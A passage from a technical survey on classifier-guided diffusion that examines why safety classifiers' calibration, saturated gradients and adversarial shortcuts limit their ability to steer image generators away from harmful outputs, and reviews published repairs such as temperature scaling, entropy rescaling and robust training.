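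These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. WildGuard's ECE on the BeaverTails benchmark, for example, is 23.2% in the older study and 12.7% in the newer one. Hu's measurements fall in the same range. Four guards averaged an ECE of 13% on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data. General-purpose language models averaged 20.5%.

The ECE can hide large differences between classifiers. Llama Guard 4's ECE is only about three points higher than Llama Guard 3's, but its cross-entropy is more than three times as high. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, is 0.127, almost the same as its ECE. When nearly all predictions are close to 0 or 1, both measures roughly equal the error rate. If about 12.7% of Llama Guard 4's predictions are wrong, the cross-entropy loss on a wrong prediction averages roughly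 13, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about two in a million. This rough estimate includes false alarms as well as misses, but a miss with such a score would receive practically no correction from guidance.

### Temperature scaling

The most common way to correct overconfidence after training is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature:

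p_T = sigmoid(f / T)

A developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labeled examples held out from training. A T above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5. With T = 2, a logit of 10 gives a p of 0.993 instead of 0.99995. Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order and signs, so the ranking of outputs and the predicted labels stay the same.

Temperature scaling can work very well when the calibration examples resemble the data the classifier will see in use. Guo and colleagues reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of their 110-layer CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Hu fitted temperatures for six general-purpose language models on half of the benchmark items and tested them on the other half, where ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. All six models were overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0.

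Liu and colleagues had less success when they fitted the temperature on one benchmark and applied it to others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, while MD-Judge's ECE on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Mattei and Loureiro warn that if the classifier makes no errors on the calibration examples, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the procedure makes every prediction more confident. This can easily happen with a small calibration set. They mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as one safeguard.

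Temperature scaling also changes guidance. The gradient of log p_T is

((1 − p_T) / T) × ∇f

At a logit of 10, setting T = 2 makes the factor on ∇f more than 70 times larger, raising it from 0.000045 to 0.0033. But this happens for every output with that logit, whether it is harmless or harmful.

### Why calibration does not remove the blind spot

In the earlier example, the classifier labeled 90.5 of every 100 outputs safe. Of these, 90 (99.45%) were safe and 0.5 were harmful outputs it missed. If its average confidence in these outputs is 99.9%, the gap is 0.45 percentage points. Since they make up 90.5% of all outputs, the gap adds only 0.41 points to the ECE, less than a twentieth of the best average in Lek and colleagues' comparison. But once guidance has removed the outputs the classifier recognizes as harmful, all the remaining harm is in this group.

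Calibrating the classifier would not solve the problem. If it cannot distinguish the misses from the harmless outputs, it must give both the same score, and the only calibrated score is 0.9945. The factor 1 − p is then 0.0055. If a developer reaches this score by temperature scaling from a logit of 10, the temperature T is about 1.9 and the original ∇f is multiplied by only 0.0029. The harmful share stays at 0.55% at any guidance scale. Calibrating a guidance classifier during training, through an extra loss term, has the same limit.

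*Beyond calibration* (2022) points out that a classifier can be calibrated and as accurate as possible while every probability it gives is wrong. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) explains that errors in opposite directions can cancel out among predictions with the same score. Here, each miss has a score 0.9945 too high, and 180 harmless outputs with scores 0.0055 too low balance it.

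Grouping cases with different true probabilities under one score causes what statisticians call grouping loss. Under squared error, this loss is the variance of the true probabilities within the group, which is also about 0.0055 here. So even a measure designed to detect this problem can be small when misses are rare.

Measuring calibration on harmful outputs alone makes the misses more visible. In the example, the classifier is almost certain about all 10 harmful outputs but right about only 95% of them, so its ECE on these is about 5%, against roughly 0.4% overall. Hu found a similar contrast in practice. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE of the five models in the main ranking, at 12.7%, but its ECE on harmful items was 31.0%, and it missed 54% of them. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem, with an ECE of 3.0% on harmful items but 73.0% on benign ones, because it flagged 85% of the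 benign content.

Correcting the misses requires information that separates them from harmless outputs, and the classifier may already contain some of it. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use a safety classifier's internal representations to estimate how likely each prediction is to conflict with the deployer's policy, then reverse some of the predictions that are probably wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the method caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed.

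Guidance becomes more effective even if a new signal separates the misses from the safe outputs imperfectly. Suppose the signal picks out 5 of the 90.5 outputs labeled safe, and these 5 contain 0.4 of the 0.5 misses. The small group's calibrated score is 4.6 / 5 = 0.92, so its factor rises from 0.0055 to 0.08. The score for the other 85.5 outputs is 0.9988, so their factor falls to 0.0012. Guidance now pushes mainly on the small group, which contains most of the misses, and a guidance scale of 10 would reduce the harmful share from 0.55% to 0.31%.

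## Vanishing guidance in image generators and attempts to restore it

Researchers have measured how guidance fades in image generators and have tried several ways of restoring it. Their experiments, none of which tested safety, used classifiers that identify the subject of an image, such as a breed of dog, and judged the results mainly by FID, which measures distance from real photographs. The usual problem was a picture that already showed the requested subject but lacked detail, so the classifier's confidence was largely justified, whereas in a confident false negative it is mistaken.

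### How early guidance fades

*Entropy-driven Sampling and Training Scheme for Conditional Diffusion Generation* contains the first measurement of the effect. The researchers generated 5,000 images and recorded the step at which the length of the classifier's gradient fell below 0.15. This happened early in almost every image, though the step varied. As a single cutoff for all images, they chose step 700 in a countdown from 1,000, less than a third of the way through sampling.

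They attribute the fading to the classifier recognizing an image before the generator finishes it. A classifier can identify a bird from an outline and rough colors long before the generator has drawn its beak. The 0.15 threshold is arbitrary, and a flat logit would also shrink the gradient. But in the paper's illustration, the classifier's prediction did converge on a single class as the gradient faded.

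*GeoGuide* (Poleski, Tabor and Spurek, 2024) tested how much the later guidance contributes by switching it off after the first 30% of steps, and the images changed little. The paper's plots show the guidance shrinking almost to zero by the end. Part of this decline comes from the sampler, which multiplies the guidance gradient by the variance of each denoising step, and that variance falls as the image gets cleaner.

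When the gradient fades also depends on the classifier. In *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) used ResNet, a standard image classifier not trained on noisy images, and applied it at each step to an estimate of the finished picture. In their example, a picture of a dog, the gradient faded only over the last 50 of 250 steps.

### Enlarging the gradient

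The simplest repair is to multiply the gradient by a larger number when the classifier becomes too sure. Entropy-driven sampling, the main proposal of the 2022 paper, bases this number on the entropy of the classifier's prediction:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has probability 1. At each step, the sampler multiplies the usual guidance by the highest possible entropy divided by the current entropy. This ratio is close to 1 at the start, when the image is mostly noise and the class probabilities are nearly equal, and it grows as the probability concentrates on one class. The size and timing of the correction therefore vary from image to image.

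The researchers compared this rule with simpler ones on 5,000 images per method. Ordinary guidance had an FID of 20.17. A constant boost after the cutoff at step 700 lowered the FID to 19.84, a boost that grew steadily during sampling lowered it to 19.42, and a boost triggered by the gradient's length lowered it to 19.08. Entropy-driven sampling reached 16.56. The comparison with the gradient-length rule is uncertain because the paper's formula boosts long gradients, while its text describes boosting short ones.

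Poleski and colleagues go further and give every push the same length. Their method, GeoGuide, divides the gradient by its own length and multiplies it by s × √D / T, where s is the guidance scale, D is the number of values in the image and T is the number of steps. If all the pushes pointed the same way, they would add up to s × √D. At the preferred scale of 0.15, this total is 15% of the length of the initial noise, which is about √D. They had expected late guidance to matter little, since the image already contains the class by then, and they also tried a version that weakens as the noise disappears, but it did slightly worse.

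The table compares these methods on the same two generators at 256 by 256 pixels. It also includes entropy-constraint training, which makes the classifier less certain. One generator was trained on labeled images and the other on images without class labels, so only the classifier could steer the second toward a particular class.

| Method | FID, generator without labels | FID, generator with labels |
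|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 12.00 | 4.59 |
| Entropy-constraint training only | 10.79 | 4.62 |
| Entropy-driven sampling only | 7.98 | 4.01 |
| Both entropy methods | 6.78 | 4.09 |
| GeoGuide | 7.32 | 4.06 |

The gains are much larger for the generator without labels, which depended entirely on the classifier. Most of the improvement comes from changing the sampling. For the generator with labels, the training method did not help, and adding it to entropy-driven sampling gave slightly worse results than the sampling alone. Stronger late guidance can also reduce variety. On the generator without labels, recall fell from 0.44 to 0.40 with entropy-driven sampling and to 0.42 with GeoGuide, although it was 0.45 with the two entropy methods combined.

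Ma and colleagues also set the gradient's length in some of their samplers. When they added guidance from a ResNet classifier to a generator that already used classifier-free guidance, they scaled the classifier's gradient in proportion to the length of the classifier-free correction. FID improved from 2.27 to 2.12.

### Entropy rescaling with two classes

A safety classifier with two classes has a highest possible entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. Let q = 1 − p be the probability it gives to "harmful". Its entropy is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which for small q is approximately q × (1 + ln(1/q)). Ordinary guidance multiplies the logit's gradient by q. After rescaling, the factor becomes

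q × ln 2 / (q × (1 + ln(1/q))) = ln 2 / (1 + ln(1/q))

The small number q cancels, leaving only its logarithm. At a logit of 10, q is 0.000045 and ln(1/q) is 10, so the factor is 0.693 / 11 = 0.063, about 1,400 times the ordinary factor. For a confident classifier, ln(1/q) is almost equal to the logit f, so the factor falls in proportion to 1 / (1 + f) instead of exponentially. At a logit of 20, it is still 0.033.

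Entropy measures the classifier's confidence in either class, so it is the same at a logit of −10 as at 10. At −10, the probability of "harmful" and the ordinary factor are both already close to 1. Rescaling still multiplies that factor by 1,400, which could easily ruin the image. A safety system would need to cap the multiplier or use it only when "safe" is the more probable class.

The rule would also affect guidance from the first step. With 1,000 image classes, the classifier's initial probabilities are nearly uniform, so the multiplier starts near 1. If 10% of a generator's outputs are harmful, a calibrated safety classifier starts with a 0.9 probability that the output is safe, and the multiplier is already 2.1.

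### Making the classifier less certain

Entropy-constraint training changes the classifier before sampling begins. It subtracts a multiple η of the prediction's entropy from the usual cross-entropy loss to penalize overconfident predictions. The researchers set η to 0.2.

The effect on a two-class classifier follows from the derivative. For an example labeled safe, the derivative of the new loss with respect to the logit is

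(1 − p) × (η × f × p − 1)

Training raises the logit when this is negative and lowers it when it is positive. With η = 0.2, the turning point is at f × p = 5, where the logit is about 5.03 and p is 0.9935. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such turning point. If the new loss held a confident output at this logit instead of 10, the guidance factor would be 0.0065, about 140 times larger than at 10. The increase would apply equally to misses and harmless outputs.

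Ma and colleagues aimed for better calibration instead. In a small comparison of three ways to guide the same generator, a lower expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the sampling steps, went with better images, as measured by a lower Fréchet inception distance (FID). A classifier trained on noisy images had an ECE of 0.51 and an FID of 8.27. ResNet had an ECE of 0.35 and an FID of 7.17. Using ResNet for most of sampling and the noise-trained classifier for the last 50 steps gave an ECE of 0.28 and an FID of 6.94.

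In the ResNet setup, giving the classifier an estimate of the finished picture instead of the noisy one reduced FID from 8.61 to 7.17. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) finds that this also stabilizes the gradient, though less than using a classifier trained to withstand noise. It also warns that the method needs a lot of memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model. Ma and colleagues avoid this by taking the gradient only with respect to the estimated picture.

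Replacing ResNet's ReLU functions, which have a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth version cut the ECE from 0.34 to 0.07, but FID improved only from 7.17 to 6.61. Since the change also smooths the gradient, better calibration may not be why FID improved.

Some theory supports the link. Ma and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently smooth estimate approaches the true probability density, its log-gradient approaches the true one too. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* points out that their proof assumes the density stays above some minimum, which excludes regions where images are extremely rare. Its own guarantee avoids this assumption, but if the average divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones falls a hundredfold, the bound on the squared gradient error falls only about tenfold. The paper also proves that no better general rate is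 possible.

*Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* turns calibration into a training loss, called Smooth ECE. For each training example, the loss adds

√((c − a)² + β)

where c is the classifier's confidence in the label it chose, a is 1 if that label is correct and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.0001. Fine-tuning Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier with this extra term improved FID from 6.15 to 5.94, or by about 3%. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that look realistic, rose from 0.77 to 0.79, while recall fell from 0.68 to 0.66.

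Smooth ECE can reward overconfidence because it measures the error on each example separately, whereas true ECE compares average confidence with average accuracy. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and nine are correct. It is perfectly calibrated, but its average loss is 0.18. If its confidence rises to 1, its calibration gets worse but the loss falls to about 0.1. The cross-entropy term reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. For a two-class classifier that is right about 90% of the time on a group of similar inputs, the combined loss is lowest at a confidence of about 94%. The paper compares the two classifiers by image quality, precision and recall, so it doesn't show whether calibration improved. For a safety classifier that is right 99% of the time, the extra term would favor even more saturation.

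### Changing what the gradient follows

Ma and colleagues also changed the quantity that guidance tries to increase. An ordinary classifier computes the log-probability of class y as that class's logit minus a normalizing term that combines the logits of all classes. They give each part its own temperature:

τ₁ × f_y − ln Σᵢ exp(τ₂ × fᵢ)

These temperatures multiply the logits, whereas the temperature in temperature scaling divides them. With τ₁ = τ₂ = 1, the expression is the ordinary log-probability, and the gradients of its two parts cancel when the classifier is certain. With τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 0.5, half of the gradient of f_y remains. In the dog example, this made the gradient grow stronger toward the end and increasingly follow the dog's outline. Lowering τ₂ from 1 to 0.5 improved FID from 6.20 to 5.27, and lowering it to 0.3 did not improve FID further.

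With all their changes, a class-conditional generator guided by a ResNet-101 had an FID of 2.19 at 128 by 128 pixels. The same generator had an FID of 5.91 without guidance and 2.97 with the classifier that Dhariwal and Nichol trained for guidance.

The method is harder to interpret for a safety classifier with separate logits for "safe" and "harmful". Adding the same amount to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount varies from image to image, it changes the gradient that the method follows. Two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every image could therefore steer a generator differently. Following the "safe" logit alone may also raise the "harmful" logit, so that the classifier's probability of "safe" does not increase.

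Ma and colleagues explain the benefit using bell-shaped clusters. The ordinary gradient combines the differences between cluster centers and can point toward a region with few images, while the gradient of the target's own term points to the center of its cluster. A dog breed plausibly has something like a center, a set of features that most pictures of it share. "Safe" covers landscapes, spreadsheets and nearly everything else, so it is much less clear what pulling an image toward a center would achieve.

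*Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* keeps the two temperatures and adds a penalty for predictions that stray from a fixed target. The target splits 90% of the probability evenly among all classes and gives the other 10% to the requested class. The researchers tried several ways of measuring the distance between prediction and target. With ResNet-101 as the classifier, the best of these, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, lowered FID to 2.13, compared with 2.19 for Ma and colleagues' method. Most of the improvement over older guidance therefore comes from Ma and colleagues' method.

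With two classes, the target gives "safe" a probability of only 0.55. One of the other measures, the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, then adds this term to the guidance:

α × (0.55 − p) × ∇f

where α is the weight of the penalty. Once p exceeds 0.55, the term pushes away from "safe". This may help to keep pictures of dogs varied, but few developers would want it in a safety filter. The Jensen-Shannon version has the same turning point but fades at high confidence. At a logit of 10 its factor is less than a thousandth of α, so almost all of the remaining push comes from the temperatures.

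### Applying the repairs to safety

The next table gives the factor that multiplies ∇f for a two-class safety classifier, assuming that the classifier computes a single logit f for "safe" and that the logit for "harmful" is fixed at zero.

| Guidance rule | f = −10 | f = 0 | f = 5 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log p(safe) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Entropy rescaling | 1,400 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.063 |
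| Temperatures 1 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same temperatures plus reverse KL, α = 1 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

All three repairs restore a substantial push at a logit of 10, for harmless outputs as well as misses. This helps when the goal is a more detailed dog, because almost every unfinished picture can use more detail, but raising a harmless picture's safety score further does not improve it.

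As with steering by the raw logit, the misses become rarer only if their logits are lower than those of the harmless outputs. In the earlier example, ordinary guidance left 90 harmless outputs and 0.5 misses, a harmful share of 0.55%. Entropy rescaling weights confident outputs by about (1 + f)^(0.69 × s), where s is the guidance scale. This weight comes from adding up the rescaled factor along the logit. The table shows the resulting harmful share for an ideal sampler, again assuming that the harmless outputs have a logit of 10.

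| Logit of the misses | Entropy rescaling, s = 1 | Entropy rescaling, s = 10 | Temperatures 1 and 0.5, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.48% | 0.14% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 12 | 0.62% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

When the misses have a logit of 8, raising the guidance scale makes a real difference. But before turning on the repairs, a developer would need to know how the misses score, which requires a set of known misses.

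Enlarging a gradient also does not correct its direction. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* criticizes entropy rescaling for this even with ordinary image classes, where the classifier has at least recognized the subject, so its gradient may point toward better details. When a classifier has missed the harm in an image, there is less reason to expect its gradient to point toward removing that harm.

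As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of these repairs on a safety classifier. The nudity-steering system of Kil and colleagues, from November 2026, uses neither entropy rescaling nor separate temperatures. A test would need harmful images that the guiding classifier passes with high confidence, and a different judge to decide whether the harm is gone. FID could not show this, because a violent image can be realistic.

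## When steering produces the classifier's own mistakes

Guidance can fail to correct a harmful output for two reasons. The classifier may score the output as almost certainly safe from the start, so its gradient is close to zero and the sampler barely changes the output. Or the classifier may score the output as unsafe and produce a large gradient, but in a direction that raises the safety score without removing the harm. The output then reaches a region where the classifier is confidently wrong, the gradient shrinks because the score is saturated, and the correction stops.

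Stronger guidance barely reduces the first failure and can make the second worse. The second also leads to misses that would be rare without guidance, so a developer who measures the classifier's miss rate on unguided outputs will underestimate the rate under guidance.

### Guidance as an attack on the classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier misjudge it, although its true class has not changed. The best-known examples are photographs with alterations too faint to see, which a classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. Researchers usually construct adversarial examples using the classifier's gradient. They change the input slightly to increase the classifier's error, recompute the gradient, and repeat, while keeping the result within a small fixed distance of the original.

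Faint changes can have large effects because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose an image has 786,432 values between 0 and 1, and the partial derivatives of the logit average 0.01 in absolute value. Changing every value by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the logit increases it by about 786,432 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 7.9, enough to raise p from 0.02 to 0.98.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* points out that classifier-guided sampling can be interpreted as an adversarial attack, since both follow a classifier's gradient with respect to the image. The paper was concerned with evaluation. FID relies on an image classifier's features, so guidance might improve the score partly by exploiting weaknesses that classifiers share. An attack is meant to produce a misclassified image and guided sampling an image that fits its label, but following the gradient can lead to either. Classifier-free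 guidance avoids the problem because it never follows a classifier's gradient.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, show an example of the second failure with an ordinary image class. They used a ResNet-50 classifier to guide a generator toward the class "indigo bird" and compared the classifier's loss at each step with its loss on 100 real photographs of the bird. In one run the guidance failed even though the loss fell to a low level, so the classifier's score alone would have suggested that the run had succeeded.

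### A shortcut in two dimensions

Suppose an image has only two features, the amount of violence h and the brightness of the background b. People judge it harmful if h is above 1, whatever the brightness. Most violent pictures in the classifier's training data were dark, so its logit depends on brightness as well:

f = 3 − 3h + 9b

An image with h = 2 and b = 0 has a logit of −3 and a p of 0.05, so the classifier recognizes it as harmful. Removing the violence entirely would mean reducing h to 0, a change of length 2, which would raise the logit to 3 and p to 0.95.

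The gradient of f is (−3, 9), which points mostly toward a brighter background. Moving the image only 0.63 in that direction raises the logit to 3 and leaves the image at h = 1.8 and b = 0.6. Its safety score is now as high as if all the violence had been removed, but only a tenth of it has.

Continuing in the same direction does not solve the problem, because h is still 1.57 at a logit of 10. The sampler has turned a harm that the classifier recognized into one that it misses, and has almost stopped correcting it. Yet this classifier could be highly accurate on pictures that resemble the training data, where violence and darkness occur together.

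### What the diffusion model contributes

An attack follows only the classifier's gradient, while a guided sampler adds the diffusion model's score, which pulls the image toward realistic ones. Suppose that for a certain prompt the generator's images follow bell curves centered on h = 2 and b = 0. In the most probable guided image, the two pulls balance. Each feature has then moved by

s × (1 − p) × σ² × slope

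where σ is the feature's natural spread (its standard deviation) and the slope is the classifier's partial derivative for that feature. The next table gives the image at which the logit reaches 3, assuming a spread of 1 for violence.

| Natural spread of b | Final h | Final b | Still harmful? | Guidance scale needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.60 | Yes | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.18 | No | 10 |

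When the generator rarely varies the brightness, its own score counteracts the shortcut and most of the change reduces the violence, though this requires a much higher guidance scale. A diffusion model therefore offers some protection against shortcuts that look unrealistic, such as a faint pattern of noise, but little against realistic ones. Real photographs vary widely in brightness, and a bright picture of a beating can be as realistic as a dark one.

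For an ideal sampler, the generator's distribution also limits how common the classifier's mistakes can become. Since no output's weight p^s exceeds 1, guidance on log p(safe) can multiply the share of any group of outputs by at most 1/Z, where Z is the average weight of everything the generator produces. In the earlier example, with 90 harmless outputs and 0.5 misses per 100, Z is 0.905, so a type of adversarial image that the generator produces once in a billion outputs would remain about that rare.

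This protection is much weaker when the prompt asks for something harmful. Suppose that for a violent prompt, the classifier correctly recognizes 99% of the outputs as harmful, 0.9% are harmless, and the remaining 0.1% are harmful outputs that the classifier confidently misses. Z is then about 0.01, so even with an ideal sampler, the share of misses rises a hundredfold, from 0.1% of the original outputs to 10% of the guided ones.

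Real samplers nudge each unfinished image instead of discarding bad ones. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) studies these nudges in generators steered by a reward, including those that use classifier guidance. It proves that, for bell-shaped distributions, samplers significantly over-optimize the reward because they estimate each step's effect from a limited number of guesses. For mixtures of these distributions, it also shows that this kind of guidance fails to choose between separate clusters. For example, a violent prompt might lead to both fights and harmless scenes. If the sampler cannot switch a fight to a harmless scene, it may only find a version of the fight with a higher safety score.

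Strong guidance can also overpower the diffusion model. *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (2026) reviews earlier theoretical work, which found that strong guidance drives samples toward the boundary of the target component. A related safeguard in training penalizes a generator for departing from its original version, but *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that this penalty mainly delays the point at which the generator exploits the reward.

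### Accurate classifiers with wrong gradients

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They add the same arbitrary function g(x) to every class's logit, which leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by ∇g.

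This exact result does not apply to ordinary classifier guidance. For a safety classifier, f is the logit for "safe" minus the logit for "harmful", so g cancels and the gradient of log p(safe) stays the same. The result does affect methods that treat the two logits separately, such as the two-temperature rule.

A second example from Srinivas and Fleuret does apply. They add a fine ripple, ε × sin(mx), to the loss, similar to the one in the earlier 50-dimensional simulation. The ripple changes the loss by at most ε but can change the gradient by an amount proportional to m × ε. They also note that noise from training can easily dominate the small loss gradient of a very confident prediction. Any method that enlarges a faded gradient may therefore enlarge the noise too.

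*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* turns the ripple into a general theorem. It requires the true probability of the target label, p(y | x), to be differentiable and to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for some nonzero share of the examples with that label. Under these conditions, there is a sequence of classifiers whose probabilities converge to the true ones while the mean squared error of their guidance stays above a positive constant. The proof constructs them as

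p̂ₙ(y | x) = p(y | x) × (1 + δₙ × sin(n × x₁))

where x₁ is one coordinate of the input and δₙ is the height of the ripple. The ripple applies only where the true probability is some distance below 1, which keeps the new probabilities valid. The gradient of log p̂ₙ is off by about n × δₙ, which explains why the gradient error in the simulation stayed constant with δₙ = 1/n and grew with δₙ = 1/√n.

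The paper's guarantee for smooth classifiers, a second theorem, rules this out. At each step, let σ² be the variance of the added noise, λ the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the original image, and d the number of values in the image. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- All data lie within a distance R of the origin, as images with bounded pixel values do.
- The classifier's probability is twice continuously differentiable. The gradient of its logarithm is never longer than 2λR/σ², and the trace of the logarithm's second-derivative matrix, a measure of curvature, never exceeds 2λ²R²/σ⁴ in size.
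- Apart from a share of at most ϵ/P(y) of the noisy examples in the target class, the gradient is no longer than C√(d + log(1/ϵ))/σ and the trace no larger than C(d + log(1/ϵ))/σ². This must hold for one constant C and every sufficiently small ϵ.
- The target label has a positive overall probability, P(y).
- The average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's is at most ε², where ε is no larger than P(y)/√2.

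The mean squared guidance error is then at most about d × ε / (σ² × P(y)), apart from a constant and logarithmic terms. The true probabilities satisfy the smoothness conditions because the noise smooths them. The bound loosens as the image becomes cleaner. Near the end of sampling, when σ² is 0.02, it is 50 times looser than for almost pure noise.

It also weakens with stronger guidance. In the paper's bound on the error of a whole sampling run, the guidance error is multiplied by s² / P(y)^s. If 90% of a generator's outputs are safe, raising s from 1 to 10 makes this multiplier about 260 times larger. If only 1% are safe, as with some harmful prompts, the multiplier at s = 10 is 10²², which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

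An experiment on handwritten digits suggests that smoothness matters for real networks as well. The researchers trained two classifiers with the same layers, one with smooth activation functions and the other with activation functions that have sharp corners. Their accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their cross-entropy losses were almost identical. The smooth classifier had much smaller gradients and less curvature, and when it guided generation, a separate classifier recognized more of the digits as the ones requested. Accuracy and loss would have given a developer little reason to prefer either classifier.

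### Training the classifier against attacks

Adversarial training is the most direct remedy. An attack alters each training example to make the classifier fail, and the classifier learns to label the altered example correctly. The gradients of classifiers trained this way tend to highlight features that people associate with the class, such as the shape of an animal.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* adapts this method to diffusion. The researchers added noise to 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet images, attacked them in up to seven steps, and stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier. Full-strength attacks on very noisy images could have overwhelmed the classifier early in training. The next table compares guidance by this robust classifier with guidance by Dhariwal and Nichol's original one, each at its best scale.

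| Guidance | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Recall was lower because the scale was higher. With both classifiers at scale 1, the robust one has better precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53). In a survey of 200 image pairs, 40.4% of the 5,018 answers favored the image steered by the robust classifier and 32.4% favored the one steered by the ordinary classifier. On the small images of CIFAR-10, however, the best FID improved only from 7.62 to 7.58.

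The paper also argues that adversarial training prevents the manipulation Srinivas and Fleuret describe, because changing the gradients would change the attack and therefore the loss. This argument fails for both of their examples. The attack follows the loss gradient, which doesn't change when the same function is added to every logit. A ripple that changes the loss by at most ε can raise the highest loss within the attack's reach by at most ε. The case for robust classifiers therefore depends on the experiments.

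The attacks in training were also very small. They could change an image by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, or about 0.002 per value if spread evenly over all 49,152 values. Guidance can change an image far more than that over a whole run. And adversarial training does not teach the classifier to recognize harms that are missing from the labels.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence that robustness and gradient size are separate problems. The paper uses flow models, which turn noise into images along a smooth path. A classifier learns to distinguish images on the generator's path from images on a path traced backward from real data, and its gradient moves the generator's images toward the real-data path. One correction improved FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.34 to 3.57. Without adversarial training, the gradients became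 unstable and extra corrections helped only inconsistently. The gradients were small when a second training measure, gradient alignment, was left out, and extra corrections did not help.

### Using classifiers not trained on noise

Developers often want to guide a generator with an existing classifier trained only on clean images. Shen and colleagues call this training-free guidance and argue that it is more vulnerable to adversarial gradients than guidance with a classifier trained on noisy images. They prove that if a loss of at most C is averaged over random noise of size σ, the slope of the averaged loss is at most about 0.8 × C/σ, however jagged the original loss. Training on noisy images gives a classifier some of this smoothing, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

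They compared the gradients by following each classifier's for 1,000 steps from a random background, without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier produced pictures that resembled the target birds, a cock and a goldfinch, but the ordinary ResNet-50 did not.

To fix this, they average the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the estimated finished image, such as shifted, resized or recolored ones. With ten alterations, ResNet-50's gradients began to show the birds' colors and shapes. Averaging tends to remove shortcuts that work only for one exact arrangement of pixels, but a shortcut such as a brighter background could remain.

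Shen and colleagues combined the averaging with an adaptive step size, so their main results do not separate the effects of the two. When they guided face images toward a sketch, FID improved from 52.2 with the method they built on to 41.3, and the images matched the sketches better. For text prompts, they guided with one version of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and graded the results with a larger version. Using a different version for grading makes it harder for an image to score well by exploiting the guiding model, although related models may share weaknesses. The match score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial gradients cannot be fully eliminated without training.

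*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* tackles gradients that change direction abruptly between steps. A classifier trained only on clean faces fell to chance accuracy less than a quarter of the way through the noising process. Used directly for guidance, it pushed images so far off course that the diffusion model could not recover, and the sampler produced no usable images. The researchers therefore applied the classifier to the estimated finished image and replaced each gradient g with a moving average:

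νₜ = 0.99 × νₜ₋₁ + 0.01 × g

Here νₜ₋₁ is the average from the previous step. With this change, guidance toward female faces had the best class-specific FID of all the setups, 13.9, better even than guidance with a noise-trained classifier. In a simpler test with pictures of sports balls, the share of images that the classifier labeled as baseballs, the requested class, rose from 30% to 91%. An alternative that also divided the gradient by its recent size made the gradient less stable at high noise levels.

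A moving average would also change the timing of a safety correction. The average starts at zero, so under a constant gradient it takes 69 steps to reach half the gradient's strength. If the classifier then becomes nearly certain that the output is safe, the push takes another 69 steps to fall by half. The average may therefore sustain an early correction after the classifier saturates, but it also sustains a push in the wrong direction for just as long.

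The accuracy figures in these tests come from the guiding classifier itself, so an image that exploited the classifier's weaknesses would count as a success. On larger face images, accuracy exceeded 99%, and the researchers observed that guidance slightly altered male faces toward what the classifier treats as female features. The class-specific FID, which compares the results with real photographs of women, fell by 7.5 points, suggesting that at least some of the change was real. A safety classifier has no equally informative comparison, because safe images vary so much that their average features would be little help in judging whether a particular harm is gone.

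## Image and text generators steered away from harm

Most published safety-steering systems first use a detector to check whether an unfinished output looks harmful, and correct it only if it does. A harmful output that the detector confidently classifies as safe gets no correction, regardless of the gradient. Researchers have tested these systems mainly on nudity, violence and toxic text. They usually count the harmful outputs that remain, without separating those the detector missed from those it flagged but steering failed to fix.

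### ASCG's gate and two-part gradient

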